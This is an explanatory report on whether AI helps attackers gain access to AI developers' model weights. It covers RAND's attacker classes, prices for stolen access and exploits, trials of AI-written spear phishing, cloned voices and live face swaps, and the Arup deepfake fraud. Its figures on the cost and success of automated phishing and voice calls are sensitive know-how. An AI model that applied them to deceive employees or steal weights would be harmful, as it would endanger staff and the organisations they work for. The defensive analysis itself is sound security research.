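# Whether AI turns technical skill into access: phishing, impersonation, automated bug finding and break-ins at AI developers

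## Skill, budget and access, and the claim that AI changes only the first

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of them, and together they encode what the model can do. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's knowledge. Security researchers therefore study who could steal weights and what a developer would have to do to stop them. Both questions have become more complicated because the models that attackers might steal can also help people break into computers.

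### What a thief would gain, and how a break-in runs

The weights are worth stealing because they cost a great deal to make and little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to rebuild either model would also need the training data and the developer's algorithmic improvements. A thief with the weights needs none of this, only the computing to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

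Theft also takes away a developer's control over how its model is used. A developer that offers its model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) explains that these controls disappear once other people have the files, that those people can train the safety behaviour out of the model, and that nobody can recall the copies. Zhang is discussing developers who publish weights on purpose, but a thief can do the same things with stolen weights.

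A break-in from outside usually has three stages. The attacker first gets into an account or machine, such as an employee's email, a laptop or a neglected server. This rarely contains the data the attacker wants, so the attacker then moves from one system to the next and from an ordinary user's permissions to an administrator's. Finally, the attacker copies the data out. This last stage is harder when the data is a model's weights, because the files of a frontier model (one at or near the leading edge) run to terabytes and defenders may notice a transfer that large.

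Attackers differ in skill, budget and access. Skill is what the attacker knows how to do, whether personally or through a tool. Budget is the money, staff and time available for one operation. Access is the ability to read, use or change something inside the target's systems or premises. A foothold is the first working access to any account or machine in the organisation, however minor. Some attackers have prior access, meaning access before they start, through a job at the target, a position at one of its suppliers, physical presence in the building, or a state's legal powers to compel and intercept. A night cleaner with a key card may have prior access but no skill, while a gifted hacker on another continent may have skill but no prior access.

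### RAND's attackers and security levels

To find out which attackers could reach the weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The team compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, or attack vectors, many of which have little to do with computers. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI systems, unusual routes to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence (including bribery, extortion and getting one's own candidate hired).

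RAND then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several of them. For example, an experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to everybody counts as OC1 for that operation. The figures are rough upper bounds.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Money | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
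| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
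| OC3, insiders | Far less expertise than a syndicate | Far fewer resources | Far fewer resources | Significant access to sensitive resources, as a senior researcher might have |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; legal cover and interception of communications |
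| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access "developed over decades", plus the state resources of OC4 |

Each step up RAND's scale adds skill, money and time together, and steps near the top also add access. RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure, but it chose to "simplify these factors into a single scale" on which every class has all the capacities of the classes below it. This makes planning easier, but it makes the scale poorly suited to studying what happens when only one factor becomes easier to obtain, because no class combines, say, OC4's expertise with OC1's money and no access.

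At OC3, skill, budget and access no longer go together. RAND put outside syndicates and disgruntled employees in this category, though they have almost nothing in common, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping implies that access can substitute for skill. It is harder to say whether skill can substitute for access, and AI's value to a weight thief depends on the answer.

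Zhang's taxonomy, which draws partly on RAND's classes, deliberately separates the bundled attributes. It scores an attacker on technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon, so that an analyst can vary one and hold the rest constant. It has no separate row for access to a particular target, although one tier of the infrastructure row covers actors with restricted or institutional access to resources. RAND has kept its scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five definitions unchanged and extends the scheme from weights to research know-how.

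RAND matched each attacker class with the security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, meaning the protection a developer needs to withstand that class. It linked the two through a table of expert scores. For each attack vector and class, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed: 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80 and 5 means more than 80. The rows below are some of those that bear most on access.

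| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after entry | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
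| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Social engineering means getting access or money by deceiving people. Its most common form is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages that push the recipient to click, pay or reveal a password. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

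The experts scored attacks against an average technology company with commonplace defences, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against a well-defended AI developer. An attack counts as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights; running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions does not count. The experts agreed much more about digital attacks and weak attackers than about spies, physical entry and the supply chain, so the left-hand side of the upper rows is the most reliable part of the table.

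RAND assigned the defences against each attack to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. Finding zero-days scores 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals, so the defence against it starts at SL2. If a cheap AI tool raised the amateurs' score to 2, the same rule would move that defence to SL1, and even a developer that wanted to keep out only amateurs would have to pay for it. Small changes in the bottom classes affect this scheme more than large ones at the top, where most scores are already high.

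### What a model cannot supply

Many discussions of AI and hacking assume that AI changes an attacker's skill but not their access. There is a good argument for this. Knowledge is easy to copy, so a language model can give a novice what an expert knows, but the novice is still an outsider. Good advice can't put them on the target's payroll, make their company a supplier the target has trusted for ten years, get them into a data centre, or give them the power to order a telephone company to cooperate.

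RAND's scores fit this picture quite well. Wiretaps, physical entry and planting a job candidate score 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, and planting a candidate still scores 1 for a criminal syndicate with ten experts and a million dollars. These routes become feasible for states, which have what the syndicate lacks. If AI gave every attacker the technical knowledge of OC5, they would still lack the "decades" in its definition.

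The surveys also treat skill and access separately. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI alters the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids, puts "reduced barriers to expertise" and the pathways by which attackers get into systems under separate headings, though it adds that the two interact in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets in ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. It also gives some support to the claim that AI changes only skill, reporting that results from tests in which a model reads a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. Seeing the code is a form of access, so these tests give the model part of what a real attacker would have to obtain.

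On this view, AI should help the weakest attackers most and the strongest little. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) finds roughly this pattern. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes, and compares the results with and without AI. The largest increases are in the scenarios for phishing by OC1 attackers and data breaches by OC2 attackers. The number of attacks falls for espionage by OC5 attackers who use current AI. These results are model outputs, not counts of real attacks, and they don't show whether the extra attempts would succeed.

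### Skills that produce access

Some skills produce access, which is a problem for the assumption that access is fixed. A person who can trick an employee into revealing a password, or find an unknown flaw in an internet-facing server, can gain access without a job at the target or a warrant. The assumption covers only the access attackers already have, not the access they can gain through skill.

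RAND's own table supports this. By definition, the amateur, the lone professional and the outside syndicate all start with no access to the target. Yet their scores for finding and exploiting a zero-day are 1, 2 and 4, which means the chance rises from at most 20 percent to between 60 and 80 percent. The difference comes from skill, staff, time and money. Scores in the supply chain row rise the same way, presumably because an attacker with no position at a supplier can break into one. Even a job belongs on the list of things a model cannot supply less clearly than it seems, because employers hire on the basis of documents and interviews, and people can fake both.

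Social engineering looks different because skill was never very scarce there. In 2024 the experts already gave amateurs a 3, roughly an even chance against an average company. That leaves AI less room to raise the odds of a single attempt and more room to make attempts cheaper. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific vectors, including flaws in machine-learning software, as attacks whose nature "could change very rapidly". It did not mark zero-days in general this way.

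Knowledge and access are easier to separate for other weapons than for cyberattacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and making a radiological one requires radioactive material, and that governments can regulate both. A cyberattack requires computers and network connections, and has traditionally also required skilled people at nearly every step, from choosing a target to deceiving its staff. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers looked for the steps that slow attackers down, starting from the security company Mandiant's records of real intrusions. For phishing, they identified researching the target, preparing the malicious content and delivering it. They judged that AI could help with the research and preparation, and with tailoring the message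 to the individual. They had not measured this, but these tasks all take work, and none requires an existing relationship with the target.

AI can also affect an attacker's budget by replacing labor. RAND's classes are based partly on the number of people and months an attack takes, and an AI agent, a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself, can replace some of both. If an attack that needed ten professionals for several months now needs two and a bill for computing, the attacker has gained budget as well as skill. An essay for the American think tank IFP, by the same writers as the RAND report, predicts that AI models will strengthen attackers with few resources.

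Skill at deception does not give an attacker the kinds of access at the far end of the table, such as a tap on a telephone exchange. It therefore challenges only the part of the assumption about first entry. How large that part is depends on how far a purely digital attacker can get toward the model weights.

### Footholds and exploits for sale

Access also costs money, as it did before language models. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into companies and sell that access to others, often to gangs that encrypt a victim's data and demand a ransom. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) traced at least $14 million in cryptocurrency to such brokers in 2025, compared with about $820 million in ransoms. According to figures it quotes from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, the average price for access to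 a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to oversupply and lists AI-assisted tools among the causes, along with more automated break-ins and the large number of passwords stolen by malware. It does not say how much of the fall each cause explains.

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) seems to report the opposite, but a newly added forum with enormous asking prices pulled up its average. The security company read the offers on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025 and found an average asking price of $113,275, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Two of the forums were new to the survey, and the average on the one without the enormous prices was almost $6,400. Asking prices may also differ from sale prices. In Rapid7's previous survey, nearly 40 percent of offers fell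 between $500 and $1,000. The two firms agree that ordinary access is cheap and control over a company's network is expensive. Sellers often offer such control. Of the permission levels they advertised in late 2025, 32.1 percent were those of a domain administrator, who can manage most of the machines on a corporate network.

RAND's lowest class of attacker, OC1, looks odd beside these prices. It describes an amateur with up to $1,000 and no access to the organisation, yet at Darkweb IQ's average price, $1,000 buys two footholds. Those would be in whichever companies the brokers had already broken into, while a thief of model weights needs access to one of a handful of AI developers. Rapid7 put 10.8 percent of the offers in information technology and gives no separate figure for AI companies. The market shows that an outsider can buy access, but it is much weaker evidence that they can buy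 access to a chosen, well-defended target.

Exploits sell at higher prices. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveys the price lists that exploit buyers had published by early 2026. One buyer, the broker Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, advertised a total budget of $30 million for zero-day exploits, which it resells to institutional clients. Flaws in edge devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet, sell for much less than other kinds. This is worrying for defenders because outsiders reach those devices first.

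Court records give a firmer price. In February 2026 a federal court in Washington sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. Williams stole at least eight exploit components from his employer's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. An OC3 syndicate could easily afford the roughly $160,000 or less he received per component, although the broker's customers presumably pay more. The same month, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian exploit broker, Operation Zero, MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports. The Treasury said the broker had acquired at least eight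 proprietary tools made for the American government, a description that matches the Williams thefts.

The case involved skill, access and budget. Skilled people at the contractor built the tools, an insider used existing access to take them, and buyers who had neither the skill nor the access could then purchase them. If AI can find and exploit flaws cheaply, some of those buyers could skip the broker. RAND cautions against treating prices as barriers at all, because states build such capabilities once and reuse them, so one more attack costs them far less than the market price of an exploit suggests.

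### What the evidence has to answer

A test of whether AI makes attackers more successful has to compare an attacker using AI with the same attacker without it, or with a competent human doing the same job, because social engineering and bug finding both worked well before AI.

If AI lowers the cost of an attack, that can matter even where the success rate stays the same, because RAND's scores apply to a single operation and an attacker could afford more attempts. An attack with a one in ten chance of success, tried twenty times independently, succeeds at least once about 88 percent of the time.

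A click on a link is not access to a system, and neither is a fraudulent bank transfer of any size. A reported flaw does not provide access until somebody has an exploit that works against a machine the target uses.

That access may not lead to anything valuable. The laptop with no useful permissions, which RAND did not count as a success, is a foothold by any ordinary definition, but an attacker who controls it may be no closer to the weights than before.

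## Experiments on deceiving people with AI-written messages and cloned voices

Researchers measure how easily people fall for phishing by sending them harmless imitations and counting who clicks the link, which leads to a page explaining the exercise. To find out what AI adds, they send AI-written emails to some people and human-written ones to others. The choice of human-written email matters a great deal, because a mass-mailed scam is much easier to beat than an email from a skilled person who has studied the recipient. Spear phishing, in which the sender studies one person and writes a message for them, used to be too laborious to do on a large scale.

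### From volunteers to whole workforces

In the early experiments, people wrote better phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 112 recruited participants. The GPT-4 emails drew far fewer clicks than emails people had designed using rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant.

A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities with a $5 reward and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly split them into four groups. One group received generic phishing, one received an email by human experts, one received emails that an AI tool had researched, written and sent by itself, and one received emails from the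 same tool that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The fully automated emails and the experts' email both had a click rate of 54 percent, and the human check raised the rate by only two points. The tool found accurate and useful information on 88 percent of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4 percent of cases. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

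This is weaker evidence of parity than it looks. Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click moved the rate by four points. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each recipient, so the experiment did not compare AI with an expert who tailors every message. Participants had also stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the tool.

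*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails tailored by AI with emails tailored by a person. The team emailed 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its phishing awareness programme. AI tailored the emails to 3,310 of them using public information about each person. A senior researcher used the same kind of material to tailor emails to another 100, chosen at random from the employees who had public information available. The researcher's emails drew clicks from 24.2 percent of recipients and the AI's from 10.0 percent. The team used small open models on its own hardware, partly for privacy. ChatGPT produced better profiles when the team tried it on a few consenting people, so a stronger model would probably narrow the gap in click rates, though the trial doesn't show by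 how much.

Czybik and colleagues also report that tailoring almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing, but part of the difference comes from who received which email. Most generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less often. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information, and between 3.3 and 7.6 percent of them clicked, depending on the subgroup, with an average of just under 6 percent. Compared with generic emails to this more comparable group, tailoring raised the click rate by about 70 percent.

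More information about the recipients did not make the AI's emails more convincing. Employees with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others, and the team found that the models paraphrased long profiles and left out the telling details. This may reassure AI researchers, whose publications and talks are easy to find, but people with long public records may also be more careful.

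In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three briefs for phishing emails, then sent the results to 9,129 employees of a large university. GPT-4's emails did slightly better overall, mostly because of one brief. The apparent sender and subject mattered far more than whether GPT-4 or the professional had written the email. About 11 percent of recipients entered data on the linked page when the email seemed to come from their own supervisor, compared with about 1 percent when it seemed to come from a colleague they did not know. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, as if an attacker already controlled an account there. The trial is therefore better evidence of how an attacker could spread from a first compromised account than of how they could get one.

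Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) ran phishing simulations in three organisations for *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*. Czybik and colleagues, who review the study, report that it had 36,699 participants and that click rates passed 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies. They also report that AI-written emails were sometimes more effective than conventional ones. These emails were not tailored to individuals.

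Older people lose large sums to online fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and twelve people clicked. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI can deceive some older people but not that it does so better than an ordinary scammer.

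| Trial | Participants | AI-written | Written by a skilled person | Generic phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54%, tailored | 54%, one email for the group | 12% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | 12.2% | 10.9% | Not tested |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails | Not tested | Not tested |
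| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.0%, tailored | 24.2%, tailored | 3.7–4.1% |

The table shows the share of people who clicked. The rates differ so much between settings that only comparisons within a row mean much, and no single rate measures how persuasive AI is in general.

### Higher success or a lower price

AI could help a phisher by making each message more likely to work or by making tailored messages cheaper to produce. The evidence that it makes messages more likely to work is mixed. Tailored AI emails work better than generic phishing emails, but compared with emails by competent human writers, they have done worse in some tests, equally well in others and slightly better in others. AI adds little persuasive power for attackers who already write well, but a lot for those who write badly or in a foreign language.

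The evidence on price is much more consistent. Heiding and colleagues did the tool's work by hand for four targets, and needed about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 to write the email. The tool did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues limited their human writer, a senior researcher, to seven minutes per email. Their models took about 45 seconds per email and cost less than three cents. At the click rates in that trial, the AI emails cost about 30 cents per click, while the researcher spent about 29 minutes per click. The researcher's 100 emails got 24 clicks. In the same time, the team's single graphics processor could have written about 930 emails, enough for roughly 93 clicks.

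Heiding and colleagues also estimated what the saving is worth to a criminal. They calculated the expected revenue from an email by multiplying the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to money (2.35 percent in their middle estimate), and the payoff ($136). With a click rate of 54 percent, an email brings in about $1.73 whether an expert or an AI wrote it. The expert loses money because half an hour of labor costs about $17 at the average American wage. The automated email makes a profit because it needs only about a minute of human time and five cents in other costs.

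The 2.35 percent is the least reliable number in this calculation. The team found no credible figure for fraud, so it used a typical rate at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales. At the team's lowest estimate, 0.6 percent, even the automated emails lose money at American wages. A criminal would also have to build the tool, which the team priced at $16,120 of an engineer's time. At Russian wages, the criminal would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to break even, depending on the estimate.

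A foothold at an AI developer could be worth far more than $136 to someone trying to steal model weights. If the developer has 2,000 employees, tailoring an email to each of them by hand, at 34 minutes apiece, would take about 1,130 hours. RAND's OC3 syndicate of ten professionals could do that in three weeks, so it would not need AI for the attack. RAND's OC1 amateur, with one working week and $1,000, could write about 70 such emails by hand or pay for 25,000 AI-written ones at four cents each. AI tailoring therefore makes the most difference to the weakest attackers, who previously had to choose between a few good messages and many bad ones.

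### From a click to an account

To get access, an attacker usually needs the person who clicked to also enter a password or open a file, and most of the trials did not record whether people did. Bethany and colleagues found that 463 of the 1,052 employees who clicked, or 44 percent, entered data on the page that opened. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email entered data, compared with less than a quarter of those who clicked on the unfamiliar colleague's. The university did not store what people typed, so nobody knows how many of the entries were real passwords. Even a real password is not enough where the organisation uses phishing-resistant login, which ties sign-in to a physical key or device.

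Some conditions in the trials made deception harder than it would be in real life. TU Braunschweig required Czybik and colleagues to announce the exercise, and the announcement told employees to delete suspicious emails. Heiding and Lermen's volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, and receiving several messages within a few days may have put them on guard.

Czybik and colleagues also made deception easier by having the university's spam filter let their emails through. This may not have mattered much, because when they exposed 3,949 emails to the filter and the university's other automated defences, the defences flagged only one. Filters do better against ordinary phishing. At Bethany and colleagues' university, automatic defences detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while 934 got past them and caused incidents.

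Researchers can't easily remove these limits, since a realistic test means deceiving people who have not agreed to it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) states that testing tailored emails on the people they target "raises substantial ethical concerns", and instead asks participants to rate how suspicious emails look. Such ratings are a poor guide to behaviour at work, because people asked to judge whether an email is suspicious are already looking for a trick.

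Most of these trials also drew their participants from universities, where invitations from strangers are normal. None took place at an AI developer. The AI-written emails came from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models might persuade more people if their developers' safeguards did not stop them from writing such emails.

### One mistake among many recipients

An attacker who wants any foothold needs to deceive only one person. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an email deceives 2 percent of recipients and the attacker contacts 200 people. If the recipients act independently, the chance that at least one is deceived is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. At three cents each, the emails cost $6. A person spending seven minutes on each would need more than 23 hours.

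However, people in the same organisation do not act independently, because once one person reports the email, the security team can delete the remaining copies, block the sender and alert everyone. Suppose people open the emails one at a time, each has a 2 percent chance of falling for it and a 10 percent chance of reporting it, and the first report ends the attack. The attacker then succeeds only if someone falls for the email before anyone reports it, which has a 2 in 12 chance, or about 17 percent. The real figure would lie between 17 and 98 percent, because many people read their email at the same time and security teams need time to react.

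Sending everyone the same email also makes the outcomes depend on each other. If an email is equally likely to fool 4 percent of people or nobody, it fools 2 percent on average, but the chance that it fools at least one of 200 people is only about 50 percent, because a bad email fails with all of them.

Tailoring each email reduces both problems for the attacker. Two hundred different emails are less likely to fail for the same reason, and the security team learns less about the others from a report of one. Heiding and Lermen argue that unique wording defeats filters that search for known phishing text. But attackers tend to reuse other details. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their emails by the sender names.

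The calculation also assumes that all 200 accounts are equally useful. If the attacker needs one of five particular administrators and has a 2 percent chance with each, the overall chance of success is only about 10 percent, however little the emails cost.

### What training achieves

Many organisations try to lower the 2 percent by training their staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee about one simulated phishing email a month. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees who clicked saw training material in four of the groups and only an error page in the fifth.

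The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percent. The organisation also required a yearly security course, and employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click. The choice of email mattered much more. The least convincing emails fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients, while others fooled more than 30 percent.

This is partly because few people received the training or paid attention to it. Only recipients who clicked saw it, typically about a tenth each time. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter. Employees who finished an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

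More than 56 percent of the employees clicked at least once during the trial. If everybody had a 10 percent chance of clicking each month, the share who had clicked at least once after eight months would be 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57 percent. This comparison is rough, because 10 percent is the median across the simulations, but it suggests that the clicks did not come from a small group of gullible people. Ho and colleagues likewise found that whether an employee avoided one email did little to predict whether they would avoid the next. Retraining only the employees who click most often would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

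Earlier studies often found that training worked, but many took place in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that those who received training after clicking did worse than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked as well as training, which suggests that people benefit more from being reminded than from what the training teaches.

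A developer with thousands of employees cannot count on all of them being vigilant every day. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the TU Braunschweig trial, recommends planning for tailored phishing to eventually compromise some accounts. Vigilance is more useful for raising the alarm. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could serve as a collective detection system, and one employee who reports an email can protect many less careful colleagues.

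### Cloned voices and automated calls

In voice phishing, an attacker deceives an employee by telephone, and cheap voice cloning now lets the attacker sound like someone the employee trusts. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener answered yes 83 percent of the time. For two real recordings of different people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent.

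Another 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. All the listeners heard strangers' voices in clips averaging about five seconds. An employee who knows the boss's voice well might do better, although a bad telephone line would make a clone harder to detect.

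In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) found that people did even worse with recordings of simulated scam calls. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5 percent of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI. The sample is small, and the recordings used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. The human speakers were recruits reading from a script, so they may have sounded less natural than people on a real call. The AI voices did not imitate anyone in particular.

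Earlier research reviewed by Bhatti and colleagues found that people often comply with scam callers even while expressing suspicion, so someone who detects a fake voice may still do what the caller asks. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) measured compliance directly in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They built an automated caller from commercial AI services and had it telephone 240 people playing employees of a fictitious company. It obtained sensitive information from 52 percent of them, at a cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success.

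Those figures probably overstate the danger, since the secrets were made up and the participants' jobs weren't at risk. The experiment also had no human caller, so it can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person. It does show that software can hold the conversation. Voice phishing used to need a person for each call, which limited how many people a phisher could reach.

Warnings reduced the caller's success rate in this experiment, from 77 percent among participants who had received no warning to 33 percent among those who had received the strongest one. This looks far better than the training result at UC San Diego Health, but these participants had received the warning as part of the exercise, while employees have to remember theirs for months while doing other work.

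### Live video

Fully automated video callers, in which AI generates the face, voice and words, are still fairly easy to recognise. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people into video calls with AI agents without telling them, and instructed the agents to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5 percent of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1 percent said they had never realised. They mentioned unnatural movement, facial expressions and tone of voice. The agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second for people in conversation.

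Participants may have exaggerated how quickly they noticed, because they learned from the question that they had been talking to an AI. The agents used stock faces, so the experiment did not test whether people would recognise a fake version of someone they knew. The team also ran automatic detectors on the same calls, setting each one so that it missed fakes as often as it raised false alarms. At that setting, the best audio detector was wrong 23 percent of the time and the best video detector 33 percent.

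A live face swap avoids several of the signs that gave the agents away, because a real person talks and reacts at normal speed while software replaces only the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports that this now requires only a single public photo and a consumer graphics card. The study tests whether asking callers to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face can expose the swap, since the software may fail on unusual poses. Six people impersonated 24 others in 108 live sessions, and some of the requests did little or nothing to expose them.

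Automated detectors judged these sessions, so the results don't measure how often a colleague would be fooled. Criminals have succeeded at least once, in the widely reported $25 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong. A face swap saves less work than automated email, because a person still has to conduct every call. It is more useful to an attacker willing to spend time on one valuable target.

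## Reported cases of impersonation by voice, video and false identity

In January 2024, the British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to a fraud in Hong Kong. It is probably the best-known case of a company losing money to deepfakes, synthetic audio or video that imitates real people. The fraudsters used less advanced technology than many retellings suggest, and they never got into Arup's computers. Other impostors have got into company systems, several of them without using AI.

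### The Arup fraud

In mid-January, an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message claiming to be from the firm's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. SC Media reports that, according to police, the employee at first suspected phishing. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) reports that the employee joined a video conference anyway, and that the doubts faded after the employee saw what appeared to be the CFO and several colleagues.

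The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week. The fraud came to light only when the employee contacted the head office in Britain. The money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

In a written reply to legislators in June 2024, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, the security secretary gave the police account of the meeting. He said the fraudsters had apparently made the video in advance, using clips and recordings of the CFO that they found online, and that they and the employee did not interact during the meeting. Some retellings instead make it sound like a normal conversation. *Who Is Liable In A Workplace Deepfake Fraud Incident?*, by the law firm Saunders, describes the participants as "discussing the transaction in measured, professional terms".

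The fraudsters staged the meeting to hide this. Citing a police briefing, The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that the fraudsters asked the employee for a brief self-introduction and gave the employee no other chance to speak. The "CFO" gave investment instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. Further payment instructions came by instant message. A police inspector told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and that fraudsters pretend to be busy so nobody asks for clarification.

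It is less clear how much of the video was synthetic. Baron Chan, the officer who briefed reporters, said that everyone in the meeting except the victim was a deepfake. But Hong Kong Free Press quotes Chan as saying that the scammers found footage on YouTube and used deepfake technology to emulate the voices, which could mean that they added fake voices to real footage. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports Arup's confirmation that the fraudsters used both fake voices and fake images. On any of these accounts, the scammers did not need software that could answer questions, which automated video callers still do badly.

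Besides holding the meeting, the fraudsters contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, which made the story more believable. The police have not said whether staff could hold a conversation in the one-to-one calls.

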